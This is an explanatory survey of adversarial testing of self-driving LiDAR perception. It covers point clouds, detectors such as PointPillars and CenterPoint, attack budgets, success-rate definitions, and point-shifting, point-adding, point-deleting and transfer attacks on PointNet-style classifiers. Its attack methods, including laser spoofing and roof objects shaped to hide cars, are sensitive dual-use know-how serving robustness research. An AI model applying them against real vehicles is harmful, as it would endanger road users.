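# Testing self-driving perception with adversarial changes to 3D points, shapes, poses and scenes

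## How self-driving systems see in 3D, and how they are attacked

A self-driving vehicle uses software to steer, brake and accelerate for some or all of a journey. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on laser sensing, describes the four modules this software usually has. Perception finds the objects around the vehicle, localization works out where the vehicle is, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control moves the wheel and pedals to follow the plan. Neural networks do much of the perception, and small or unusual changes to their input can make them miss an object or detect one that isn't there. Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for such changes, by an attacker or by a tester acting as one.

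Perception is the natural place to search for weaknesses because it handles the raw sensor data. A planner typically works from perception's output, such as a list of boxes with labels like "car" or "pedestrian". Kim and Kaur (2024) point out in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that an attack on perception therefore affects the planner indirectly. If a parked car is missing from the list, the planner may not steer around it.

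### From laser pulse to point cloud

Suppose the car is parked 30 metres ahead. A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor on the self-driving vehicle's roof fires a pulse of infrared light, and a photodiode detects the reflection about 200 nanoseconds later. Half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. The sensor also records the pulse's horizontal and vertical angles, so each echo gives one point with coordinates (x, y, z), often with a fourth number for the strength of the reflection. Sweeping pulses across the scene produces a set of points called a point cloud. Rotating sensors stack several lasers, or channels, on top of each other. Guesmi and Shafique list models from the Velodyne VLP-16 of 2016, with 16 channels and a range of 100 metres, to the VLS-128, with 128 channels and a range of 300 metres.

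A lidar point cloud contains many points, but few of them land on a distant object. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) gives about 180,000 points every tenth of a second for one 64-channel sensor and about 30,000 per frame for a 32-channel one. Those points cover the whole street, and the beams spread apart with distance. The Hesai XT32 spreads 32 channels over 31 degrees, roughly one degree apart. At 10 metres, neighbouring scan lines are about 17 centimetres apart, and eight or nine of them hit a car 1.5 metres tall. At 50 metres, the gap is 87 centimetres, and only one or two hit the car. The horizontal gaps widen at the same rate, so the number of points on the car falls roughly with the square of the distance. Occlusion reduces the number further, since the laser reaches only the sides of the car that face it, and a van in between may block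 most of those.

Missing returns are also a risk. A pulse may fail to come back because a dark surface absorbed it, it passed through glass, or the target was out of range. Kim and Kaur note that the system treats all of these cases as the absence of an object.

A point cloud also has no order. It is a list of coordinates, so shuffling the list leaves the scene unchanged but changes the input to a network that expects a fixed order. Convolutional networks, the standard networks for images, slide small filters over neighbouring pixels, so they rely on the fixed grid that a photograph has and a point cloud lacks.

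Many vehicles add cameras, which supply colour, texture and far more measurements per object, but only weak evidence of depth. Guesmi and Shafique explain that combining the two relies on the assumption that at least one sensor gives reliable information under most conditions. An attacker who can disturb both at once makes that assumption less safe.

### From points to features

Before a network can find the car, it has to turn the points into features, the lists of numbers its later layers work on. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) solves the ordering problem with max-pooling. It passes every point through the same small network h, which outputs K numbers, and for each of the K positions it keeps only the largest value that any point produced. In symbols, f({x₁, …, xₙ}) = γ(max h(xᵢ)), where γ is the final layers, which turn the K maximum values into class scores. Reordering the points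 doesn't change these maximum values, so it doesn't change the scores.

At most K points supply the K maxima, and Qi and colleagues call these the critical points. Deleting any other point leaves the output unchanged, as does adding points that don't exceed any existing maximum. Qi and colleagues present this as robustness, which it is against random noise or missing data. But Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) observed in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* that the PointNet paper had not studied robustness against deliberate manipulation. The critical points give an attacker a small set of points to target first.

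PointNet was designed for about a thousand points, but a road scan has about 100,000. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) divides the space into small boxes called voxels. To find cars, it uses a region 70.4 metres long, 80 wide and 4 high, with voxels measuring 0.2 by 0.2 metres on the ground and 0.4 in height. This gives 1.4 million voxels, of which typically more than 90% are empty. From each occupied voxel, the method keeps at most 35 points, chosen at random, and a PointNet-like layer condenses them into one feature vector. The voxels form a regular grid, so ordinary convolutions can process the feature vectors. The parked car fills a block of about 20 by 8 by 4 voxels, with points mostly in the voxels along its near sides.

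Convolution in three dimensions is slow. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) avoids it by dividing the scene into vertical columns, or pillars, with bases 16 centimetres square and no horizontal cuts. Each point is described by nine numbers: its three coordinates, its reflectance, its offset in three directions from the average point in the pillar, and its offset in two directions from the pillar's centre. A linear layer and a max-pooling step reduce each pillar to one feature vector. Placing the vectors at their pillars' positions on the ground produces a kind of overhead image that a fast 2D network can process. Lang and colleagues report 62 scans per second, against 4.4 for VoxelNet.

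In a grid-based model, moving a point slightly within its cell changes the features gradually, but moving it across a boundary removes it from one cell's calculation and adds it to another's. These models still use max-pooling within each voxel or pillar, so a few points can dominate there too.

### From features to boxes

A classifier such as PointNet labels a single object already cut out of the scene. A detector must also find the objects and output a box, a class and a confidence score for each. The last part of the network, the detection head, produces these outputs in one of two common ways.

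An anchor-based head starts from template boxes spread across a top-down view of the scene. PointPillars uses a car template 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high, placed at 0 and 90 degrees. Training labels each template by its intersection over union (IoU) with the real cars' boxes, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A template is a positive example if its IoU is above 0.6 or if it is the best match for a real car. Other templates count as background if their IoU is below 0.45, and training ignores the rest. When the detector runs, the head gives each template a score and seven corrections to its position, size and rotation. Several templates usually respond to the same car, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it too much.

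Yin and colleagues' detector, CenterPoint, replaces the templates with object centres. Its head produces a heatmap over the ground plan for each class, treats every local peak as the centre of an object, and reads the object's size, height, rotation and velocity from the features at that spot. They argue that templates aligned with the vehicle's own axes fit badly when other cars stand at an angle, as happens during a turn, and that points avoid this problem because they have no orientation. Replacing a template-based head with theirs on the same encoders raised mean average precision, a summary of detection accuracy over all classes, by 3 to 4 points. Yin and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the laser often hits the side of a car and not its centre, so they added a second stage that also reads features at the faces of the predicted box.

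To hide a parked car from an anchor-based detector, an attacker has to lower the scores of all the anchor boxes around it. If only the best box's score drops, non-maximum suppression will keep the next best instead. A centre-based detector marks each object as a peak in a heatmap, so the attacker has to lower the car's peak without raising another beside it.

### Adversarial examples

The idea of adversarial examples came from work on photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network that did well on new images could fail on images that people could not tell apart from them. They suggested that such inputs are extremely rare yet lie close to virtually every ordinary input, as rational numbers lie among the reals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial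 example as an ordinary input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that leads the model to a wrong answer with high confidence.

Their best-known case is a picture of a panda. They calculated, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and then shifted each value by 0.007 in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

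Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's parameters, J its error and ε the size of the shift. The altered picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that if a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight moves the sum by εmn. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

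An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, such as labelling a parked car a bench or a boat. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose, such as "pedestrian". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) adapts the formula to targeted attacks by replacing the true label with the desired one and subtracting the shift, which reduces the error measured against the desired label.

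In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients like the one above. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. They can still estimate gradients by nudging an input number up and down and comparing the results, but this takes many queries. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models with different designs, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker build an example on their own model and try it on someone else's. The US standards body NIST (2025) uses white-box, black-box and transferability as headings in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

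### Points, objects and scenes

For a photograph, the input is the pixels. In 3D, an attacker or tester can intervene at several stages before the network produces its output, and what a failure would mean on a road depends on which stage they choose.

The most direct attack edits the recorded point cloud. The parked car stays as it is, and after the scan the attacker moves each point xᵢ to xᵢ + δᵢ, deletes points or adds new ones. Xiang and colleagues stress how much this differs from attacks on images, where nobody can insert an extra pixel. New points can go anywhere, which gives the attacker great freedom but also an enormous space to search. Xiang and colleagues concede that placing such points in the real world remains an open question. In spoofing, an attacker tries to do part of this by shining light into the sensor, so that it records returns that no surface produced or loses returns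 that it should have had.

The attacker can instead change a physical object, for example by strapping an oddly shaped load to the roof of the parked car or placing a specially made box next to it. The sensor then scans the scene as usual. The attacker controls only the object's shape and perhaps its material, while the geometry of the beams determines where the points fall. This is much more restrictive than editing a file freely, but it requires no access to the vehicle's computer.

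The third possibility is to vary the scene and leave the car itself unchanged. A tester describes the scene with a few interpretable parameters, such as the angle of the parked car, the height of the camera, the direction of the light or the weather, and searches for values at which the system fails. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2018) call these semantic attacks and argue that they are more likely to occur naturally than pixel noise. This is plausible, since a low sun occurs without an attacker, but the claim doesn't rest on a count of events on the road. Their object-detection test also used rendered camera images, so it doesn't show how a LiDAR detector behaves under the same changes. "Adversarial" has a looser sense here too, because the changes can be easy to see, as when a car is turned through 90 degrees.

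Within about two years, research moved from attacks on rendered images to attacks on 3D data and simulated driving. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017), Zeng, Liu and colleagues put a renderer (software that draws a picture of a 3D scene) in front of an image classifier. They altered surfaces, materials and lighting instead of pixels, and found this possible but harder than changing pixels. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) describes related attacks that use lighting and unusual object poses. In all of these attacks, the network still received a flat image. In September 2018, Xiang and colleagues claimed the first adversarial examples made specifically for networks that take in 3D data, while acknowledging a concurrent study that had tried existing image methods on PointNet with little effect. By December 2018, Hamdi and colleagues were attacking a driving agent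 in simulation. In 2024, Kim and Kaur still judged LiDAR point clouds less susceptible to attack than images, but found the attacks growing in number and sophistication.

The experiments use a small set of shared data and software. The frame and scene counts for the road datasets come from *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

- ModelNet40 is a collection of 12,311 computer-made models of single objects in 40 classes, used to test classifiers on shapes with no street around them.
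- KITTI, from 2012, holds about 15,000 frames of camera and LiDAR data from real roads, and its usual benchmark covers cars, pedestrians and cyclists.
- nuScenes, from 2019, has 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, recorded with cameras, radar and a 32-channel LiDAR, with ten classes of object.
- The Waymo Open Dataset, published in 2020 by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, is much larger, with 1,150 scenes and about 230,000 frames.
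- CARLA is a driving simulator in which a tester can set the weather and the road and let the system under test drive.

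## Defining the test: what may change and what counts as failure

Before searching for failures, a tester has to decide whether the test represents a deliberate attacker or a natural hazard, how much access the search has to the model, and which quantities may vary and by how much. The tester also has to decide how to score the system's response and which scores count as failure. Published studies make these choices differently but use the same terms, so readers can't compare a 40% "attack success rate" in one study with 40% in another without checking the definitions.

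An attacker picks the worst case on purpose, so a single reliable failure matters even if its conditions are very unusual, whereas a natural hazard matters in proportion to how often it occurs. In *ATLAS*, a benchmark of simulated spoofing, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) define the attacker as someone near the road with a synchronised laser, who knows the sensor's published scan pattern but nothing about the detector. Other studies are harder to classify. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) optimise the shape of a rooftop object so that it hides the car underneath. They add that the situation is plausible without an attacker, since people carry furniture and canoes on their roofs. That is true of roof cargo in general, but ordinary cargo isn't shaped to hide a car from a detector. *A New Adversarial Perspective for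 LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) adds water mist and smoke to recorded scans, and either could come from an attacker or from ordinary traffic. To treat the result as a natural hazard, a tester would need to know how often such mist or smoke occurs, as well as how often it causes a failure.

*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks into its testing software. The model runs as a separate service, and only white-box attacks may request gradients from it. Gkillas and colleagues describe white-box results as an upper bound on the risk, but this is true only if the search finds the worst case, and gradient searches can miss it.

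"Black-box" also covers very different amounts of access to the detector. The roadside attacker in ATLAS never queries it. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for a search that takes its gradients from a substitute detector but queries the target detector at every step, keeping a change only if the target does worse as well.

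### One formulation for different tests

Hamdi and colleagues give a formulation that covers all of these tests. A list of d numbers, the parameters μ, sets up an environment E, and each number has a minimum and a maximum. At each time step t the environment produces an observation oₜ, and the system under test, called the agent A, responds with an action aₜ. The environment moves to its next state, sₜ₊₁ = E_μ(sₜ, aₜ), and returns a reward rₜ. The score for the whole episode is the sum of the rewards:

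Q(A, E_μ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The agent fails when Q(A, E_μ) ≤ ε, where ε is a score threshold that the tester chooses to suit the task. (In the panda example, ε was the size of the change to a pixel.) The fooling distribution covers the allowed parameter values at which the agent fails. Hamdi and colleagues train a generative network to sample from it, but the definition works with any search method.

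Three familiar tests follow from different choices of A, μ, Q and ε.

| | Pixel attack | Detector test | Driving test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | An image classifier | YOLOv3, a detector for camera images | A network that steers a car in CARLA |
| Parameters μ | A number added to each pixel value | Eight numbers, including camera distance and the angles of camera and light | Camera height, camera pitch and weather |
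| Length of episode | One step | One step | Until the car arrives or time runs out |
| Score Q | Lead of the true class over the best wrong class, or 0 if it has no lead | Highest confidence for the true class | Share of five routes completed |
| Threshold ε | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the pixel attack, the ranges only keep each pixel at a valid brightness. They would let a tester replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, which the classifier would correctly label a gibbon. The usual attack therefore looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier fail. This requires a way to measure the size of a change, which the general formulation does not specify.

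The detector's score doesn't depend on where the box is. This matters little in Hamdi and colleagues' rendered scenes because each contains only one object. But if the detector missed a parked car on a street with several cars, a confident box around a neighbouring car would still produce a high score, so road tests also require the predicted box to overlap the right object.

In the driving test, Q can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With ε at 0.6, the agent fails if it misses its destination on two of five routes, but passes if it misses on only one. A tester who wanted a stricter safety standard could set ε at 0.8 and would find more failures in the same runs.

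The same formulation applies to LiDAR. Moving every point in a scan of 100,000 points involves 300,000 parameters. Cheng and colleagues reshape an object whose surface has 162 vertices, which involves 486. The driving test has only three parameters, so a tester can cover their range far more thoroughly.

### What replaces "imperceptible"

A person can compare an original photograph with an altered one and confirm that both show a panda. Point clouds are harder to judge by eye. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) explains that people recognise a shape from motion, texture, shading and outline together, whereas a point cloud has no texture or shading. It adds that earlier attacks had largely overlooked this difference. Nobody looks at the point cloud in a self-driving car, so the tester needs a limit that keeps the correct answer the same and allows only altered inputs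 that could really occur.

**Distance budgets.** The simplest limit caps how far each point may move. Gkillas and colleagues require ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ r for every point i, where δᵢ is the point's displacement and r is the allowed radius. This is easy to compute, but it treats all directions alike, even though sliding a point along a car door preserves the door's shape and pulling it outwards makes a bump. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) criticises such norms because they do nothing to encourage shifts along the surface. A cap loose enough to allow useful slides therefore also allows every point to move off the surface at once. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) also finds that capping the largest change is not enough, and adds a limit on the Chamfer distance.

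The Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point in one cloud to its nearest neighbour in the other. It doesn't depend on the order of the points, and it still works when an attack adds or removes some. Zhang et al. (2024) note in *Eidos* that it is less effective against a few outliers. Suppose a scan has 1,000 points on a car and an attacker adds ten more, each half a metre from the surface. The average distance from the new cloud to the old one is about 5 millimetres, the same as if every point had drifted by that much.

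The Hausdorff distance uses the largest nearest-neighbour distance instead of the average, so it would be half a metre for those ten points. It has the opposite weakness, because once one point has moved to the limit, all the others can move as far without increasing the measured distance. Xiang and colleagues saw both effects when they added points to shapes. Under a Hausdorff limit, more of the added points sat noticeably off the surface than under a Chamfer limit, but the furthest was much closer to it.

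**Smoothness and size.** For an object that has to be built, the limits apply to a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. Tu and colleagues confine the corners of the triangles to a box and penalise roughness, measured as the sum of the squared distances from each corner to the average position of its neighbours. Cheng and colleagues use the same approach, with a box 1.4 metres long, 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre tall. An object that fills this box is plainly visible on a car roof.

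These limits allow shapes that nobody could make or mount. A smooth surface can pass through itself, or rest on the roof at a single point. The roughness penalty also has a small weight (0.001 in Cheng and colleagues' baseline attack), so the search can keep a spike if it hides the car well enough. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that box limits and smoothness don't adequately capture physical feasibility. They set the reflectivity of every point to zero, which isolates the effect of shape but leaves the object's material out of the test.

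**What the sensor can record.** Tu and colleagues object to editing points freely because a LiDAR fires its lasers at fixed angles, and no real scene could produce some of the edited clouds. The ATLAS benchmark divides the view into rays, using 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 beams, and keeps only the point nearest the sensor on each ray. A fake point therefore replaces a real point behind it, but is dropped if it lies behind a real one. Based on published spoofing experiments, the benchmark lets an attack inject 100 to 1,000 points, or remove 90 to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide.

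Budgets like these become outdated as spoofing hardware improves. Zhang and colleagues cite one device that injected 4,200 points and another that injected 16,000, so their limits exclude attacks that researchers have already carried out. But their simulation may overstate the attacker's accuracy, because it centres the removal on the target car's true centre in every frame where the attack fires, which a person with a laser at the roadside may not manage. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on real spoofing equipment to future work.

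**Plausible scene ranges.** When the parameters describe a scene, each has a minimum and a maximum, and Hamdi and colleagues rely on these ranges to exclude unrealistic attacks. Separate ranges still allow impossible combinations, such as an early-morning sun angle with noon brightness. They also treat a rare camera angle the same as one that occurs on every journey. But narrow ranges exclude hazards the tester didn't think of. The right ranges depend on the vehicle, since a camera height that is absurd for a small car may be normal for a lorry.

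### Counting successes

The simplest success rate divides failures by attempts. Hamdi and colleagues draw settings from their search method and report the share that fail, meaning Q ≤ ε. The allowed ranges and the threshold affect this share as much as the search does. Settings drawn at random instead of by the search made YOLOv3 fail 45.7% of the time on average across 12 kinds of object.

For LiDAR spoofing, Zhang and colleagues count an injected phantom as a success if the detector draws a box around it with an IoU of at least 0.7, and a removal as a success if no box overlaps the real car that well. Guesmi and Shafique describe a success rate for phantoms that also requires the detector's confidence to exceed its usual threshold. Raising that threshold would reduce the number of successful phantoms and increase the number of hidden cars, even with the same attack and network.

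An IoU of 0.7 is a strict requirement for a car. If a predicted box 3.9 metres long is perfect except that it sits 70 centimetres too far forward, its IoU is just under 0.7. If the box is 1.6 metres wide, a sideways error of 30 centimetres also puts it below the threshold. In both cases the car counts as hidden, even though the planner would receive a box in nearly the right place. Because the rate depends heavily on this threshold, Tu and colleagues also plot the share of cars found at a range of IoU values.

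Cheng and colleagues use the same name, attack success rate, for the relative fall in mean average precision:

ASR = (p₀ − pₐ) / p₀

Here p₀ is the average precision before the attack and pₐ the average precision under it, so a fall from 80 to 60 gives 25%. This doesn't mean the detector missed 25% of the cars, because average precision also falls when it draws boxes where nothing exists. The result also depends on how the tester measures overlap. One of Cheng and colleagues' roof objects scored 24% against PointPillars when they compared boxes in plan view and 44% when they compared them in 3D, where the height has to match too.

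Average precision over a whole dataset can also barely change when an attack on a single target succeeds. In ATLAS, the average precision of a detector that combines eight successive scans fell only from 74.4 to 74.1 under the densest stationary phantoms, even though 54% of those phantoms succeeded.

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) exclude objects that the detector already missed on clean data, because they argue that including them inflates the attack success rates in existing studies. For the remaining objects, an attack succeeds if the detector gives the wrong class, or the right class with a confidence below 0.15.

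Suppose a test contains 100 objects. The detector misses 20 before the attack and 36 under it, including the original 20. The naive rate is 36%. But the attack hid only 16 of the 80 objects initially detected, so the rate among those is 16/80, or 20%. In general, if m is the share of objects missed before the attack and a is the share of initially detected objects that the attack hides, the naive rate is m + (1 − m)a. This exceeds a by m(1 − a), so the inflation is largest for weak attacks. In this example, an attack with no effect would have a naive rate of 20%.

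The 36% doesn't measure the attack's effect, but it is still useful because the planner has to handle all 36 missing objects, whatever the cause.

The detector may also find objects under attack that it missed before. If it recovered 4 of the original 20 misses and the total missed was still 36, then the attack hid 20 of the 80 objects detected at first, or 25%. The number detected would still fall from 80 to 64, a relative drop of only 20%, because the recoveries offset some of the losses. Readers can work out any of these rates if the tester reports how many objects the detector found at first, lost and recovered.

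Tu and colleagues left out clean misses in 2020, and the mist and smoke study also did so before 2026. That study counts a vehicle as detected only if its confidence exceeds 0.5 and its IoU exceeds 0.7. The confidence cut-off can matter more than whether clean misses are left out. A car whose confidence drops from 0.6 to 0.4 counts as hidden under the mist study's rule but as detected under Chandorkar and colleagues' cut-off of 0.15. They justify this cut-off by saying that planners typically accept detections down to 0.10 or 0.15. Their average rates were the same at 0.10 and 0.15, but raising the cut-off to 0.25 increased the rate for one attack from 48% to 54%.

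They also report that their rate differs from the standard one by at most 0.02 on the Waymo data. If the standard rate there includes clean misses, as their criticism implies, the formula above can be used to estimate how many. At a success rate near one half, a gap of 0.02 means that the detector had missed only about 4% of the objects before the attack, so the inflation on that dataset would be small.

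## Moving, adding and removing the points of a single object

The simplest target for a point attack is a classifier such as PointNet. Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet using shapes from ModelNet40. They sampled 1,024 points evenly over the surface of each shape and scaled the points to fit a ball of radius 1, so a shift of 0.01 is 1% of the radius. They took 25 objects from each of ten classes and tried to make PointNet misclassify each object as each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 targeted attacks.

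### Searching for a small change

An attacker wants PointNet to output the target class t, and also wants the points to move as little as possible. Xiang and colleagues combine the two goals in one quantity and minimise it:

f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′)

Here x is the original cloud, x′ is the altered one, D measures the distance between them, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The term f is a margin loss. PointNet gives every class i a raw score Zᵢ, and f is the target's shortfall against the best of the other classes:

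f(x′) = max(max Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0), with the inner maximum taken over i ≠ t

Suppose PointNet gives a bottle a score of 9 for "bottle" and 4 for the target, "vase". The margin loss, f, is then 5. The search calculates how a small movement of each point would change the total loss, moves the points slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. Once "vase" has the highest score, f is 0 and only the distance term is left to reduce, so the search moves the points back towards their original positions. If they move too far back, "bottle" scores highest again, f rises above 0, and the search moves them away again. It settles near the boundary between the two classes.

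If λ is too large, the points hardly move and the classifier still labels the object a bottle, but if it is too small, the change is obvious. Xiang and colleagues therefore ran a ten-step binary search over λ and kept the successful cloud closest to the original. All 2,250 attacks succeeded.

This method gives every attack a different size of change, which makes two attacks hard to compare. The alternative is a hard budget. The search minimises f(x′) alone, on condition that D(x, x′) ≤ ε, usually by projected gradient descent. Each step lowers f and then, if the new cloud exceeds the budget, replaces it with the nearest cloud that doesn't. With Δ for the displacements of all the points, η for the step size and Π for the projection back into the budget, the update is

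Δ ← Π(Δ − η∇f, ε)

If the budget allows 0.18 along each axis and a step would bring a point's shift along x to 0.25, the projection cuts that shift to 0.18. If the budget instead limits the combined size of all the shifts and a step exceeds that limit, the projection shrinks them all by the same factor. Attackers often add a constant κ to the gap inside f so that the search continues until the target class leads by κ, because a cloud well past the boundary is more likely to fool a slightly different network.

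### Measuring the change

Four measures of D are common in this work. The first two require each altered point to have a known original, so they suit attacks that only move points.

- L2 is the combined size of all the shifts, √(Σ‖δᵢ‖²), where δᵢ is the displacement of point i.
- L∞ is the largest shift of any point along any one axis.
- Chamfer distance, the average nearest-neighbour distance, here uses squared distances from the altered points to the original ones, as in Xiang and colleagues' attacks.
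- Hausdorff distance takes the largest of those squared distances.

If every point in a cloud of 1,024 points moves 0.01 along one axis, the L2 size of the change is √(1,024 × 0.01²) = 0.32. This is the same L2 size as moving a single point 0.32 straight out from the surface.

| Measure | Every point moves 0.01 | One point moves 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| L∞ | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Chamfer (squared) | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 |
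| Hausdorff (squared) | about 0.0001 | about 0.1 |

If all the points move the same way, the object slides by 1% of its radius and keeps its shape. But the single point sticks out by a third of the radius, which anyone looking at the cloud would notice. Neither L2 nor the squared Chamfer distance separates the two cases. A Chamfer distance without the squares is worse, because it is 32 times smaller for the outlier than for the slide.

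Xiang and colleagues' attacks had a mean L2 size of 0.30, close to this example, and ranged from 0.09 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.47 for the hardest. About 80% of the points moved less than 0.005, so the other 200 or so must have moved about 0.02 each to produce a size of 0.30. Most of the change was therefore spread across a fifth of the cloud rather than coming from one extreme point.

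### Adding points

Xiang and colleagues narrow the search for places to add points by starting the new points exactly at the object's critical points and letting the optimisation move them. They discard any that end up within 0.01 of the surface. Every attack succeeded. Attacks using the Chamfer distance left an average of 51 added points, the furthest 0.42 from the object, and those using the Hausdorff distance left 88, the furthest 0.18 away.

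Scattered points look like noise, so Xiang and colleagues also tried adding compact shapes. They gathered critical points from eight objects of the target class and placed balls of 32 points where these clustered. One ball succeeded in 78.8% of attacks and three in 99.3%. A single ball also had to be larger, averaging 0.54 across, compared with 0.18 when there were three. Miniature aeroplanes of 64 points each succeeded less often, in 54.6% of attacks with one and 97.3% with three. Xiang and colleagues chose aeroplanes to imitate small drones hovering near the object, but added the points in software without scanning any drones.

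### Removing points

Deleting a point is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) instead move the point to the centre of the object, which has nearly the same effect. Points at the centre contribute little to the shape, and the centre is in the same place for every object. They tested this on thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 points in one and moving the same 100 to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs.

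The saliency score of a point is then

s = −(∂L/∂r) · r²

where L is the classifier's loss and r is the point's distance from the centre. A high score means that moving the point inwards would raise the loss. The factor r² comes from a rescaling of the distance and gives outlying points more weight. Since the importance of a point depends on which others remain, the attack deletes a few points at a time, about five per round, and recalculates the scores after each round.

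Deleting 200 of the 1,024 points in this way reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% for random deletion and 58.1% for the best method based on critical points. Saliency ranks every point, whereas the critical points are an unranked set. Some points have negative saliency scores, and deleting them improved accuracy.

The deleted points tend to cluster, so the attack removes recognisable parts of an object. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a bench that could mislead a person too after losing 5% of its points. It is then no longer clear that the classifier is wrong. Xiang and colleagues avoided this problem by forbidding deletion, so that the points would still cover the surface.

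### Hiding the change in the surface

Xiang and colleagues described their shifted clouds as nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* found that such attacks typically leave visible outliers, which simple filters can remove. Later attacks therefore add terms to D that keep the surface plausible.

An attack by Tsai and colleagues combines the Chamfer distance with a nearest-neighbour loss, which penalises moving a point away from its neighbours. The loss prevents isolated spikes but not a rugged surface. The geometry-aware attack, GeoA3, uses the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances and adds a term for local curvature to preserve features such as flat tabletops and sharp edges.

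Even when the altered cloud is smooth, an attack may depend on the exact positions of its points, in which case sampling new points from the same surface would undo it. An earlier study moved the altered points back onto the original surface after each step, and its success rate fell. A variant of GeoA3 instead moves points perpendicular to the surface, along the surface normal, so that the search deforms the object itself. This variant was tested by rebuilding a mesh from the altered points and sampling new points from it, and by 3D-printing the mesh and scanning the print.

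*PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence against hidden perturbations, describes two more recent attacks. The shape-invariant attack, SI-Adv, uses a reversible change of coordinates to move points while preserving the shape. HiT-ADV deforms regions where the surface is complex and its curvature changes sharply, because an extra bump is harder to notice there.

Li and colleagues also argue that hiding a change leaves a different kind of trace, a fine jitter in the points. If neighbouring points move in opposite directions, their shifts largely cancel and the overall shape barely changes, so the usual distances stay small. Engineers call this jitter a high-frequency signal, and defenders can use a filter to look for it. The mathematical argument shows that jitter is an easy way to stay within a distance limit, but not that every attack must use it. An attack that bends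 a whole region smoothly might not produce jitter.

### AdvPC and attacks that transfer

All these attacks use the gradients of the target network, which a real attacker may not have. When Xiang and colleagues tested their shifted clouds on other networks, only 1.9% to 5.5% of the attacks succeeded, even counting any wrong label as a success. Their attack that added three balls fooled a PointNet retrained from a different initialization 48.3% of the time, but other kinds of network only 8.9% to 16.9% of the time.

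Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, set out to improve transfer with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the cloud from that list. (Hamdi also led the work on semantic attacks, SADA.) They trained the auto-encoder G on ordinary ModelNet40 shapes and then froze it. The attack has to fool the classifier both before and after the rebuilding, so it minimises

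(1 − γ) · f(x′) + γ · f(G(x′))

while no coordinate moves more than ε. With γ at 0, this is the ordinary hard-budget attack. A higher γ gives more weight to the rebuilt cloud, but it also lowered success on the network under attack, so Hamdi and colleagues settled on 0.25.

The argument for better transfer is that the auto-encoder has learned what ordinary shapes look like and smooths away most changes that don't resemble them. When it rebuilds the object, it should remove a perturbation that exploits a quirk of one classifier. A perturbation that survives must have pushed the object towards the shape of another class, so other networks trained on the same shapes should make the same mistake. In one example, the auto-encoder turned an altered toilet into something like a chair.

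They tested AdvPC on Xiang and colleagues' 250 objects with four classifiers: PointNet, two versions of PointNet++, and DGCNN. PointNet++ applies PointNet to nested neighbourhoods, at one scale in one version and at several in the other. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and recalculates the links at every layer. The attacks were untargeted. The table gives the percentage of objects misclassified, with the result for Xiang and colleagues' attack at the same budget in brackets.

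| Attack made on | Budget ε | PointNet | PointNet++, several scales | PointNet++, one scale | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.18 | 98.8 (100) | 20.4 (8.4) | 27.6 (10.4) | 22.4 (6.8) |
| PointNet | 0.45 | 98.8 (100) | 18.0 (8.8) | 26.8 (9.6) | 20.4 (8.0) |
| PointNet++, several scales | 0.18 | 13.2 (6.8) | 97.2 (100) | 54.8 (28.4) | 39.6 (11.2) |
| PointNet++, several scales | 0.45 | 18.4 (7.2) | 98.0 (100) | 58.0 (29.2) | 39.2 (11.2) |
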